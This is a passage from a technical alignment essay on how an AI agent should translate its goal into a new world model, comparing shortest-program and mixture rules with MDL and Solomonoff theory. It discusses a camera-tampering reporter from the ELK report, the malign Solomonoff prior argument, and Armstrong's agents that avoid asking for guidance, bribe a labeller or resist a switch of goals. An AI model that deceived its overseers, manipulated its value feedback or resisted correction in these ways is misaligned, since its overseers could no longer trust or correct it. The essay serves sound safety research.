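One could instead choose a familiar object and give it the same utility under every bridge, but the result depends on which object is chosen. Suppose two bridges have equal weight. Under the first, a large crystal translates into 10 old-model diamonds and a heap of dust into 1. Under the second, the numbers are reversed. If utility is the number of old-model diamonds, the crystal and the heap both average 5.5. If the heap is the unit, the crystal is worth 10 heaps under one bridge and 0.1 under the other, for an average of 5.05. If the crystal is the unit, the heap likewise averages 5.05 crystals, so the agent prefers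 whichever object is not the unit.

Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as another. Whichever envelope a person holds, she can reason that the other contains either half or double her amount, so it holds 1.25 times as much on average and she should swap. Her mistake is to treat the amount in her own envelope as a fixed unit when it differs between the two possibilities.

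The mixture rule avoids the problem as long as the agent leaves utilities on the scale of the old model. But suppose a bridge translated each ordinary diamond into 1,024 old-model diamonds and still fitted well. If the agent were choosing only how many diamonds to make, this bridge would rank the options exactly as the intended bridge does, but with 1,024 times the stakes. A designer who thinks an ordinary diamond should be worth the same under every bridge would scale that bridge's utilities down, and would then have to defend using an ordinary diamond as the unit.

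### When the shortest bridge is the deviant one

So far the deviant bridges have been the longer ones, which the shortest-bridge rule ignores. If the shortest bridge is deviant, that rule gives it complete control over the decision.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how this could happen. They imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose forecast looks best. A plan that puts a picture in front of the camera may look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe, so the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure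 of the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts and reports where the diamond is. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool the person. If we treat the predictor as the new world model and the person's picture of the vault as the old one, each reporter is a kind of bridge between them.

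Whether a preference for short programs favours the direct translator or the human simulator may depend on how the predictor works. The translator seems shorter at first because it needs only a definition of each concept, while the simulator has to contain a complete model of human beliefs and a way to draw conclusions from it. But the simulator's length stays the same as the predictor moves from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields. The definitions needed to count the people in a room may keep getting longer, until the simulator is the shorter program. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they think other mismatches between models could have the same effect.

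*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* offers a partial reply. The instruction "predict what humans think" is short, but a system that follows it must still learn to reason as humans do, which is not simple. The essay accepts that direct translation may still be much more complex. The reply is weaker for bridges than for reporters, because a program that computes a bridge receives both models as input and so doesn't have to contain the old model. It needs only an instruction to infer an old state from the observations that the new model predicts. The resulting bridge should also fit well, because it infers the old state from the same observations that state has to predict.

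Averaging helps if the bridges are close in length. Suppose tampering with the camera has a utility of 1 under the simulator bridge and 0 under the direct one. Guarding the diamond has a utility of 0.95 under the simulator bridge, because the video looks slightly less reassuring, and 1 under the direct one. Under the shortest-bridge rule, the agent tampers whenever the simulator bridge is even slightly shorter. Under the mixture rule, it guards the diamond unless the simulator bridge has more than 20 times the weight of the direct one, which requires it to be about 4.3 bits shorter. If it were 20 bits shorter, the agent would tamper under either rule.

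Christiano and colleagues considered other ways to penalize the human simulator. One is to limit computing time, since the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. They found this more promising, but the simulator could still be faster if training never required difficult inferences. Another is to prefer reporters that work with few predictors, because a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor, while a simulator needs only its video. A bad reporter could defeat this by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers when paired with any other. The check would be short if the predictor were simple to describe.

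The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* examined proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. In its counterexample, the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers vary as required but do not depend on what happened to the diamond.

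### Simulated worlds inside short programs

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a stranger way for a short program to be deviant. The Solomonoff prior ignores how long programs run, so a short program that simulates a universe can have a large weight. Intelligent beings might evolve in that universe and work out that someone elsewhere is using this prior. They could then make part of their world match that person's observations until she faced an important decision, and then change the output.

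Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then misleads need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because the beings devise the deception themselves and nobody has to write it into the program. Starting from Conway's Game of Life, a very simple simulated world on a grid, he guesses that a suitable universe takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify. He estimates that the observations behind an important decision contain a million bytes of information or more.

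Xu's argument concerns sequence prediction. The corresponding worry for bridges is a program that simulates such a universe, gives both models to its inhabitants and outputs the translation they choose. By Xu's lower figure, the universe alone would take 80 bits, so the program could not compete with the corridor's 3-bit bridges. It would be a danger only if an honest translation took hundreds or thousands of bits, as it might for a very large predictor.

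Critics doubt that the inhabitants could carry out the plan. In the online discussion *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, one argues that nothing inside a simulated world reveals which part of it becomes the program's output, so the inhabitants can only guess. Christiano, who proposed the original argument, replies that they could send the same message through many possible outputs at once. He adds that a program that reads the data from one ordinary camera also needs a very unusual output rule. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the problem that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. A commenter replies that understanding a prior well enough to influence it may take far less computing power than running it.

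*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who now finds the argument coherent. A non-malign hypothesis needs bits to locate the one observer whose data it predicts. If simulators care only about decision-makers, that focus already supplies much of this information. But the essay also lists many conditions that the simulators' universe must meet, including being simple, producing intelligent life fairly quickly, having enormous computing power and containing beings who care about influencing other universes. The author guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice", and notes that a hypothesis that predicts interference loses weight as time passes without any, though a deviant bridge that fits the data exactly would not lose weight this way.

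In the discussion below that essay, a reader suggests considering only programs under a fixed length and running time. Another replies that the search might then find an efficient predictor with goals of its own. A strict time limit on bridges could rule out programs that wait for a civilization to evolve, but not necessarily the human simulator, which needs only enough time to draw an inference in the old model.

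## How quickly does each rule correct a wrong bridge?

An agent may start with the wrong bridge under either rule. If evidence about the right one arrives later, the weights change and the agent can correct itself, but this may take much longer under one rule than the other. The closest theorems concern sequence prediction, where a predictor sees one symbol at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol.

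### Two bounds from sequence prediction

Suppose one hypothesis on a countable list, with prior weight w, generates the sequence. A mixture predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. Its error at one step is the squared difference between its probability and the true probability, summed over the possible symbols. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total of these errors over the infinite sequence is at most ln(1/w).

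Poland and Hutter proved much larger bounds for MDL. The dynamic version finds the shortest two-part code for the sequence with each possible next symbol added, then converts the code lengths into probabilities. Once these are rescaled to add up to 1, the expected total error is at most 1/w + ln(1/w). The static version finds the shortest two-part code for the symbols seen so far and predicts with that one hypothesis, so it corresponds more closely to the shortest-bridge rule. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (2005) gives it a bound of 21/w.

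| Description length of the true hypothesis | Mixture | Dynamic MDL | Static MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 1,031 | 21,504 |
| 20 bits | 14 | about 1 million | about 22 million |

These totals also limit the number of bad predictions. At 20 bits, the mixture's probabilities are off by more than 0.1 at most about 1,400 times on average, while the limit for dynamic MDL is about 105 million.

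The small bound for mixtures has a short proof. The probability that a mixture gives to the whole sequence is a sum over hypotheses, and one term is w times the probability under the true hypothesis. A code based on the mixture therefore uses at most log₂(1/w) more bits than a code based on the true hypothesis. The expected number of extra bits is the sum of the expected Kullback-Leibler divergences at each step, measured in bits. The squared error at each step is no larger than the divergence measured in natural logarithms, so the total expected squared error is at most ln(1/w).

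Dynamic MDL starts with the same allowance for error, because it uses the largest term of the sum, which is also at least w times the true probability. But its values for the possible next symbols can add up to more than 1, and rescaling them adds to the allowance at every step. Poland and Hutter show that these additions can total 1/w.

Prediction errors affect an agent's losses by changing its actions. For two-symbol sequences and losses between 0 and 1, Poland and Hutter prove that an agent acting on static MDL's predictions loses at most 42/w + 2√(42L/w) more than an agent that knows the truth, where L is the total expected loss of the agent that knows the truth. The average excess loss per step therefore goes to zero, but at 20 bits (w = 2⁻²⁰) the first term alone is about 44 million. For a mixture, ln(1/w) replaces 21/w, which reduces the first term to about 28.

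### Elimination and majority vote

Hutter explains the gap with hypotheses that predict every symbol with certainty, so a single mistake eliminates a hypothesis for good. Suppose there are N of them with equal weights. A predictor that uses one remaining hypothesis at a time may eliminate only that one when it errs, so it can make up to N − 1 mistakes. A predictor that follows the majority errs only when at least half of the remaining hypotheses are wrong. Each mistake therefore eliminates at least half of them, which allows at most log₂ N mistakes. With 1,024 hypotheses, the limit is 1,023 mistakes for the first predictor and 10 for the second.

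The same reasoning works for unequal weights. If the true hypothesis has weight w, a weighted majority makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. Elimination in order of weight makes fewer than 1/w, because the weights sum to at most 1, so fewer than 1/w hypotheses can come before the true one.

To see how this could happen with bridges, suppose the old model doesn't specify how many flaws a crystal can have and still count as diamond. There are 1,024 bridges of equal length, one for each limit from 0 to 1,023, and the correct limit is 1,023. The agent is shown a crystal with one flaw, then one with two, and so on. It accepts or rejects each crystal as diamond, and then a person tells it the right answer.

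An agent that commits to one bridge and breaks ties in favour of the lowest limit starts with a limit of 0 and wrongly rejects the first crystal. The correction eliminates only that bridge. The agent moves to a limit of 1, wrongly rejects the second crystal, and continues in this way until it has made 1,023 mistakes. An agent that follows the majority accepts the first crystal, because 1,023 of the 1,024 bridges accept it. It can make a mistake only at the last crystal, when the two remaining bridges disagree.

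This example has the same structure as the one Poland and Hutter use to show that their bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The true sequence consists of 1s forever, and each rival predicts some number of 1s followed by 0s forever. At every step, one surviving rival predicts a 0 and all the other hypotheses predict a 1. Dynamic MDL compares only the best hypothesis for each symbol. The two have equal weight, so it gives each symbol a probability of one half. With 1,024 hypotheses, its total error is 511.5, while the mixture's is about 1.3.

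The number of mistakes the committed agent makes depends heavily on the order of the evidence. If the first crystal had 1,000 flaws, one label would eliminate 1,000 bridges, and the agent could make few further mistakes.

The mixture rule follows the majority only when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If accepting a bad crystal does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the agent accepts a crystal only when more than 90 per cent of the weight is on bridges that classify it as good. A mistaken rejection may therefore eliminate as little as 10 per cent of the weight. With 1,024 equally weighted bridges, the limit rises from 10 mistakes to 65, still far below 1,023.

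### Does the gap persist for coins?

The slow example uses hypotheses that change abruptly from 1s to 0s. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, showed that MDL does not in general do better when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. In their example, the true coin is fair, and the other candidates land heads with probabilities of 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the one before. All these coins have the same weight. If that weight is 2^(−20), static MDL's expected total squared error in estimating the chance of heads is at least about 12,500, while a mixture's is below 14.

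The total squared error is large because every rival coin adds a similar amount. A coin whose bias differs from the true one by d takes roughly 1/d² tosses to rule out, and it adds d² to the total at each toss for which MDL selects it. A coin with nearly the true bias therefore adds about as much as one with a very different bias, but over many more tosses.

This kind of slowness does less harm because the expected error after n tosses is at most a constant times K/n, so it soon becomes small even though the total error keeps growing for a very long time. In the example of 1s and 0s, Dynamic MDL's error instead stays at one half until the last rival is gone. Poland and Hutter also find that the total error is at most a constant times K when coins of equal weight do not cluster near the true one. With only N coins, it is at most a constant times (N + K).

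### Convergence over the whole future

An agent that plans ahead needs to predict more than the next symbol. Hutter measures the distance between two hypotheses by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. This includes events that take forever to check, such as every future raven being black. He proves that the distance between static MDL's current choice and the truth goes to zero with probability 1. The truth must be on a countable list, but the symbols need not be independent and the source may change over time. For mixtures, the same conclusion follows from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

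The proof compares the probability each rival assigns to the data with the true probability. If the ratio of the first to the second tends to zero, MDL eventually stops selecting that rival. Hutter shows that otherwise the rival's predictions about the entire future must converge to the true ones.

The theorem does not give a rate of correction. If the predictor starts with "1s forever" and the truth is "n 1s, then 0s forever", no observation can reveal the error until the 1s stop, and n can be arbitrarily large. Correction is also delayed when the predictor forecasts h steps ahead and learns only h steps later whether it was right. It can then repeat the same mistake h times, which multiplies both the elimination limit and the majority limit by h. A diamond-maker that learns whether each crystal is a diamond only after making a thousand more would face the same problem.

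Hutter applies his theorem to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximize a reward. If the agent follows a fixed policy and gives less weight to distant rewards, MDL's estimate of the policy's future reward converges to the correct value. He warns that this result is weaker than it may appear, because an agent that always follows the policy with the highest estimated reward may never explore enough to find out that it has underestimated another. For example, a diamond-maker that rejects every carbon-14 crystal never learns what people would have said about one.

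### Why observations do not correct an exact-fitting bridge

All these theorems assume that one hypothesis on the list is true, but they guarantee only that the predictions will become accurate. The predictor may never identify the true hypothesis, because observations may never rule out a wrong one that predicts equally well. Exact-fitting bridges predict equally well from the start, so their relative weights never change, however many observations the agent makes. Statisticians call such hypotheses unidentified.

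In the corridor where the sensor doesn't distinguish left from right, an agent with the wrong bridge can therefore satisfy all these theorems and still stay at the wrong end forever.

Waiting also does little to help the agent compare bridges with different amounts of misfit, because it can compute the misfit as soon as it has both models. After that, the weights can change mainly when people supply evidence about what they meant, or when the agent revises its models or its estimates of the description lengths.

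### Correction by labels

Two bridges that agreed on every observation may disagree about whether a person looking at a sample will say "this is carbon". Predicting what she will say is a classification problem, where each hypothesis gives a probability to a label for a given input. Here the input is a state of the new model, and the label is the old-model term a person applies to it. Poland and Hutter prove that the bounds for static and dynamic MDL still hold for classification, for any sequence of inputs.

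Suppose people mislabel one sample in ten, and the narrow carbon bridge is correct. The proton bridge starts with 64 times the narrow bridge's weight. Each time a person correctly says that a carbon-14 sample is not carbon, this ratio falls by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

| Correct labels for carbon-14 samples | Weight of proton bridge relative to narrow bridge | Share of narrow bridge |
|---|---|---|
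| 0 | 64 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 7.1 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 92% |

With misfit to the labels now included in the total, the shortest-bridge rule switches to the narrow bridge after two labels, as does the mixture rule if the stakes are equal. Each label counts for about 3.2 bits, so a bridge that is 20 bits longer than its only rival needs seven labels to overtake it. The bound of millions applies when a very large number of wrong bridges can take the lead one after another and each must be corrected separately.

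The labels must include cases where the bridges disagree. If people only label ordinary carbon, the proton bridge keeps its 64-to-1 lead. The classification theorem covers the inputs the agent has met, but a diamond-maker may create states that nobody has labeled. Whether it should request a label for such a state depends on how burdensome the request is.

Labels can also favour a deviant bridge. The human simulator translates states into whatever a person would believe about them, so when a tampered camera fools the person, the simulator predicts her label better than the direct translation does. More labels of this kind would make both rules worse.

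### When people's labels match no bridge

Even with labels, the bounds require one of the candidate bridges to be correct, apart from occasional labeling errors. But people may use a word inconsistently. Suppose they label 60 per cent of carbon-14 crystals as diamond, perhaps because some want abrasives and others want jewels, while the agent still assumes that one of the two carbon bridges is right and that one label in ten is a mistake.

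Each acceptance then adds about 3.2 bits to the proton bridge's lead and each refusal subtracts the same amount, for an average gain of 0.63 bits per label. After 100 labels the lead has grown by about 63 bits. Both rules now treat every carbon-14 crystal as diamond, although people reject 40 per cent of them. Averaging does no better because the mixture now gives almost all its weight to the proton bridge, which is often wrong.

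If people accept exactly half of the crystals, the lead wanders. After 100 labels, the numbers of acceptances and refusals typically differ by about 10, which shifts the lead by about 32 bits. The mixture puts nearly all its weight on whichever bridge is ahead, so its verdict switches almost as abruptly as that of the shortest-bridge rule. Adding a probabilistic bridge that translates such a crystal into diamond half the time would solve the problem in this case. More generally, Poland and Hutter suggest that anyone who doubts that the list contains the truth may do better with a method whose guarantees don't require the truth to be on the list.

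### Reversing the goal

An agent may change bridges without new information about the goal. It can only estimate description lengths, and a longer search may reveal a shorter program for a bridge it had ranked second. Replacing the new model with a still newer one can change every length, because each program takes the models as input.

In the earlier corridor example, where the sensor doesn't distinguish the ends, an agent using the shortest-bridge rule has walked to the right end when it finds that the mirror-image bridge is 0.1 bits shorter than the one it has been using. (The fraction could come from a code based on probabilities.) Under the new bridge, the left end has a utility of 1 and the right end has none, so the agent walks back. If the ranking reverses again, it returns to the right end. If each crossing lowers utility by 0.05, then after 20 crossings the agent has lost 1 in utility,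 which is the full value of the goal.

Under the mixture rule, the weights in this situation are about 0.517 and 0.483. Moving to the left end gains 0.034, less than the penalty for walking there, so the agent stays put. It would move if strong evidence arrived, but not for a tiny change in length.

A diamond-maker could do more damage. Under the proton bridge, it might fill a warehouse with carbon-14 crystals, then switch to the narrow bridge and break them all up to make room. If it later switched back, it would want the crystals it had destroyed.

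These reversals may never end. In an example from Poland and Hutter, two hypotheses assign rising probabilities to the next 1 as a run of 1s continues. The first assigns 3/4, 3/4, 15/16, 15/16 and so on, while the second assigns 1/2, 7/8, 7/8, 31/32 and so on. The second's probability for the sequence so far, divided by the first's, alternates between values above and below its limit of about 0.74. With suitable prior weights, MDL therefore changes its choice at every step.

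Switching endlessly between two hypotheses does no harm to prediction, since they soon agree almost perfectly about the next symbol. But if the agent kept switching between two bridges that send it in opposite directions, it would never finish anything.

Poland and Hutter also prove that the choice settles with probability 1 if every hypothesis treats the symbols as independent and never gives a possible symbol a probability below some fixed positive limit. Labels with a constant error rate of one in ten meet this condition, so if people label randomly drawn samples and one bridge is correct, the labels should eventually stop causing an agent that uses the shortest-bridge rule to switch. A designer could also let the agent switch only when a rival is at least 5 bits shorter. That would prevent reversals over fractions of a bit, but in the carbon example the agent would keep a wrong bridge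 for up to two more labels.

### A motive to steer the evidence

An agent that expects its weights to change may try to influence how they change. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the example of an agent that doesn't know whether it should value cakes or deaths and gives each a weight of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which is right, and it has already worked out that the answer will be "cakes".

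If the agent asks, it will value only cakes and bake one, which is worth 1. If it does not ask, its weights stay at one half, and causing three deaths is worth 1.5. It therefore avoids asking, even though it judges each future by the values it will have then. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have been eager to ask and willing to give something up for the answer. The problem is that its current weights do not reflect an answer it can already predict.

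Armstrong's remedy is a condition on the weights. In terms of bridges, it says that for every bridge φ, every action a and every fact h,

E[w(φ | h, a)] = w(φ | h).

The left side is the weight the agent expects to give φ after taking action a, assuming h is true. The right side is the weight it gives φ now, on the same assumption. Learning can raise or lower the weights, but the agent cannot expect any action to move them in a particular direction. Armstrong calls this conservation of expected ethics, by analogy with a rule that holds for Bayesian beliefs about facts.

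The condition has to mention h because the agent can otherwise exploit facts it does not yet know. Suppose it will soon learn whether cakes or deaths are easy to make, and it can make three of the easy option or one of the hard one. If it asks for guidance, a reliable source will say that the hard option is right. Asking leaves its overall expected weights at one half, since either option could turn out to be hard. But asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent again avoids asking. The full condition forbids this because, if cakes are easy, asking would predictably lower their weight from one half to zero.

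A mixture can meet the condition if it treats labels as evidence about a fixed fact, namely what people meant when they stated the goal, and accounts for the agent's influence on the labels. Suppose bridges A and B have equal weight, and the agent can make three objects that count only under A or one that counts only under B. An honest person answers correctly nine times in ten, but the agent could bribe her to say "A".

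| What the agent does | Expected utility if it trusts a bribed answer | Expected utility if it discounts a bribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Asks honestly | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Bribes her to say "A" | 2.7 | 1.5 |

If the agent applies the usual error rate to a bribed answer, its weight for A rises to 0.9 every time, and the bribe is the best option. If it recognizes that she would have said "A" whatever she meant, the answer provides no evidence, so the weights stay at one half and asking honestly is best. The agent again has a motive to bribe if the designers define the right bridge as whatever people end up saying, because it can then change the right answer by changing what they say.

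Armstrong doubts anyone yet knows how to build such an agent in general. He also suspects the full condition may be too strong to be useful, so designers might have to apply it to only some facts. They might also want to give the agent an extra desire to learn its values, but this would upset the balance. An agent rewarded for being sure of its values might avoid a person who was likely to disagree with what it had already heard.

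Armstrong also describes an agent that pursues one utility function at a time, which suits the shortest-bridge rule better. Ordinarily, an agent committed to bridge A has a reason to resist any switch to B. He removes that reason by adding a constant to the agent's utility when it switches. If the agent could have expected 0.95 by continuing with A and expects 0.6 under B, the constant is 0.35. The agent then expects 0.95 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking or causing the switch.

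But this agent doesn't prepare for the switch either, because until then it acts as if it would follow A forever. Armstrong accepts that it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. For example, a diamond-maker about to move from the proton bridge to the narrow one would use all its ordinary carbon as fuel to make one more carbon-14 crystal.

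## What do normalized maximum likelihood and refined MDL recommend?

The shortest-bridge rule minimizes the length of a two-part code, so its defenders might appeal to the minimum description length (MDL) principle. The two-part code is the oldest form of MDL, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. He and others later developed one-part codes, and Grünwald credits a 1998 survey by Barron, Rissanen and Yu with the first summary of the resulting theory, refined MDL. Refined MDL gives less support to committing to one bridge than the two-part code does, but it doesn't support averaging over bridges either, because it measures only how well a family of hypotheses predicts data.

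### How a two-part code wastes bits

If several hypotheses allow the same data, a two-part code has several codewords for that data, but the sender uses only the shortest. The unused codewords take up room that would have allowed shorter codewords for other data.

The waste can be large. For example, the sender might use the 1,024 equally long bridges that differ in how many flaws a crystal can have and still count as diamond to transmit one label, "diamond" or "not diamond", for a crystal with one flaw. One bit would be enough for the label, but a two-part code needs 10 bits to name a bridge, which then determines the label.

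A smaller example allows an exact comparison of codes. Suppose two bridges, A and B, are equally long, and a sensor shows either 1 or 0. The old model gives a reading of 1 a probability of 0.9 through bridge A and 0.4 through bridge B. Naming a bridge takes 1 bit, which halves each probability:

| Codeword | Reading 1 | Reading 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Name A, then encode the reading | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Name B, then encode the reading | 0.20 | 0.30 |

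The sender names A when the reading is 1 and B when it is 0. Those two codewords have a total probability of 0.75, so the remaining 0.25 goes to codewords the sender never uses.

Coding regret is the number of extra bits a code uses compared with the best hypothesis in hindsight. If the reading is 1, the best hypothesis is A, which gives that reading a probability of 0.9. The two-part code gives it only 0.45, so its regret is 1 bit. If the reading is 0, the best hypothesis is B, which gives it 0.60, while the code gives it 0.30, so the regret is again 1 bit. No code can have zero regret for both readings, since it would need to give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, which add up to 1.5.

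### Normalized maximum likelihood

Normalized maximum likelihood (NML) starts with those impossible probabilities and divides them by their sum:

p_NML(x) = max p_φ(x) / Σ max p_φ(y).

Each maximum is over the bridges φ in the family, and the sum is over all possible data y. In the example, NML assigns probability 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 to a reading of 1 and 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 to a reading of 0. The family's parametric complexity is the logarithm of the normalizing sum, here log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 bits.

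NML's regret is the logarithm of the sum for every x, because the best hypothesis in hindsight gives x probability max p_φ(x) and NML gives it that number divided by the sum. NML therefore has the lowest worst-case regret. Any other distribution must give some x a lower probability than NML does, because both add up to 1, and its regret for that x is higher. Grünwald attributes the result to a 1987 paper by Shtarkov.

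| Code | Probability of 1 | Probability of 0 | Regret if 1 | Regret if 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge A alone | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.585 |
| Bridge B alone | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.170 | 0 |
| Two-part code | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.469 | 0.778 |
| NML | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

Dividing the two-part code's numbers by their total, 0.75, gives the NML probabilities. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) treats the two-part code as a special case of NML without this division.

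Parametric complexity can also be explained without codes. For a finite family, Grünwald shows that the normalizing sum equals the number of hypotheses minus the total probability of mistaking one for another. If A is correct, the sensor shows 0 with probability 0.1, which makes B look better. If B is correct, it shows 1 with probability 0.4, which makes A look better. The sum is therefore 2 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.5.

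With ten independent readings, those two chances fall to about 0.013 and 0.055. The sum rises to 1.93 and the complexity to 0.95 bits, so the two-part code's 1 bit is almost optimal. The two-part code wastes the most bits when the data can barely distinguish the bridges.

### Mixtures and sequential codes

NML is one way to give a whole family a single distribution, and a Bayesian mixture is another. The mixture's code is never longer than a two-part code with the same prior, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term.

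The equal mixture in the table has a worst-case regret of 0.778 bits. A mixture with a weight of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B matches NML for one reading, because it gives a reading of 1 a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. With two readings, no single pair of weights matches NML. NML gives "1, 1" a probability of 0.491, which a mixture matches only with a weight of 0.51 on A, and "0, 0" a probability of 0.218, which a mixture matches only with a weight of 0.41 on A. Grünwald and Roos report that exact matches between NML and a Bayesian mixture occur only in quite special cases.

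A third option is a sequential code, also called a prequential code. The sender and receiver predict each observation from the earlier ones, and the total code length is the sum of −log₂ of the probability they gave to each observation that occurred. The sender doesn't have to encode a hypothesis, because the receiver can work out the same predictions. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that this avoids a difficulty with two-part codes for neural networks, which require choosing how precisely to round every parameter.

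Suppose a family contains a bridge for every probability θ of a reading of 1, and the data are 0, 0, 1. After two 0s, the best-fitting θ is zero, so encoding the final 1 with it would take infinitely many bits. The usual remedy is to start with half an imaginary 0 and half an imaginary 1. The three predictions then give the actual readings probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/6, so the code length is 4 bits. The best bridge in hindsight, with θ = 1/3, needs about 2.75 bits, so the regret is about 1.25 bits. For three 0s the regret is 1.68 bits, while NML's regret is 1.53 bits for any three readings.

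### Large samples and Jeffreys' prior

For a family with k adjustable parameters and n observations, the parametric complexity is approximately

(k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ.

Here I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the predictions change when the parameters change slightly. With several parameters it is a matrix, and |I(θ)| is its determinant.

The first term reflects how finely data can distinguish parameter values. With n observations, two values are distinguishable only if they differ by roughly 1/√n, so there are about √n distinguishable values for each parameter. Naming one of them takes ½ log₂ n bits. The second term depends on the shape of the family. For a single probability θ, the Fisher information is 1/(θ(1 − θ)) and the integral is π, so the complexity is about ½ log₂ n + 0.33 bits. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.65 bits, close to the exact value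 of 3.72. (Grünwald's tutorial prints a figure that is 3 bits lower, which would make the complexity negative for samples smaller than about 40.)

The same integral appears in a prior that Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1946 for cases with no useful prior knowledge. The prior weights each parameter value in proportion to √|I(θ)|, so regions that contain more distinguishable hypotheses get more weight, and it doesn't depend on the choice of parameterization. A Bayesian mixture with Jeffreys' prior has nearly the same code length as NML when the sample is large. For the probability θ, this mixture is exactly the sequential code that starts with half an imaginary observation of each kind.

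Grünwald says the large-sample formula requires that the normalizing sum and the integral be finite, that the best-fitting parameter stay away from the edge of its range, and that the family behave like an exponential family, a class that includes coins and normal distributions. It also usually requires far fewer parameters than observations. When these conditions hold, a well-designed two-part code has a code length within a small constant of NML's, so the objection to two-part codes is stronger for small samples and for crude codes.

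### Parameters that no observation can determine

Bridges easily violate these conditions. Suppose each bridge in a family has a parameter θ that sets the probability of a sensor reading and a parameter ψ that sets how many diamonds the bridge places in a region nobody observes. Changing ψ changes the translated goal but none of the predictions. The Fisher information for ψ is therefore zero, so the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero everywhere and the formula gives a complexity of minus infinity. Jeffreys' prior is also undefined, because its weights are all zero and cannot be normalized.

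The actual parametric complexity is still well defined. Adding ψ creates no new distributions over readings, so the normalizing sum is the same as for θ alone. A designer could drop ψ and use Jeffreys' prior for θ, but that prior would not weight the different values of ψ, which are what matter for the goal.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended MDL to "singular" models, where different parameters can produce the same distribution or the Fisher information matrix can have a determinant of zero. Neural networks are their main example. They constructed a two-part code that gives a distribution a shorter codeword if a larger volume of parameter values produces nearly that distribution. When the data come from a distribution in the family, the code's excess length over that distribution is about

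λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of nearly correct parameters shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter, and m, the multiplicity, adjusts for the shape of the region. In a regular family, λ is half the number of parameters and m is 1.

In the family with θ and ψ, λ is only ½, because ψ does not affect the fit. So under this code an undetectable parameter does not make the code length grow faster, whereas K includes the bits needed to state its value.

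Partly detectable parameters have an intermediate effect. If a reading is 1 with probability ½ + ab/4 and the correct probability is ½, then every pair (a, b) with a = 0 or b = 0 is correct. The volume calculation gives λ = ½ and m = 2, so the excess grows as ½ log n − log log n, whereas it grows as log n for a regular family with two parameters.

Urdshals and colleagues found that Pythia language models with larger estimated learning coefficients tended to be harder to compress, so the coefficient may also be useful in practice. But their theorem compares a code with the distribution that generated the data, whereas NML's guarantee compares the code, on every possible sequence, with the hypothesis that fits that sequence best in hindsight. The guarantee covers even sequences that no hypothesis in the family makes likely.

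*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects the same coefficient to mixtures over programs. Troiani and Murfet construct a machine that uses random bits to choose a parameter ever more precisely while it writes out data. The probability that it writes a given string is within a factor of about 5.2 of the string's probability under a Bayesian mixture over the family. Solomonoff's mixture includes this machine, so its code length exceeds the Bayesian mixture's by at most a constant, however long the data are. A mixture over all programs therefore achieves the short code length of a singular family without anyone selecting the family first. This upper bound on code length is for mixtures and does not apply to NML.

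### Applying the theory to bridges

None of these works discusses bridges between world models, so the consequences for the two rules are inferences from their definitions.

Refined MDL does not recommend acting on one hypothesis as if it were correct. In the two-bridge example, encoding with A alone risks a regret of 2.585 bits and encoding with B alone risks 1.17, and both are worse than any code in the table that uses the two together. Grünwald and Roos define an "MDL estimator" that selects a single hypothesis, but they treat estimation separately from prediction and allow predictions from a distribution outside the family. Their estimator can identify the bridge that gives the best short summary of the data, but the theory does not address whether an agent should rely entirely on that bridge.

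The theory doesn't support the mixture rule either. The mixture rule needs weights for bridges, but NML only gives probabilities for data. An agent that knows a reading of 1 has a probability of 0.6 still doesn't know which old state a new state translates into, so it can't calculate U(φ(s)). The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 that reproduced NML for one reading don't help, because no weights reproduce it for two readings. NML would be enough for a goal that depended only on sensor readings, such as maximizing AIXI's reward signal, but an agent with that kind of goal wouldn't need a bridge.

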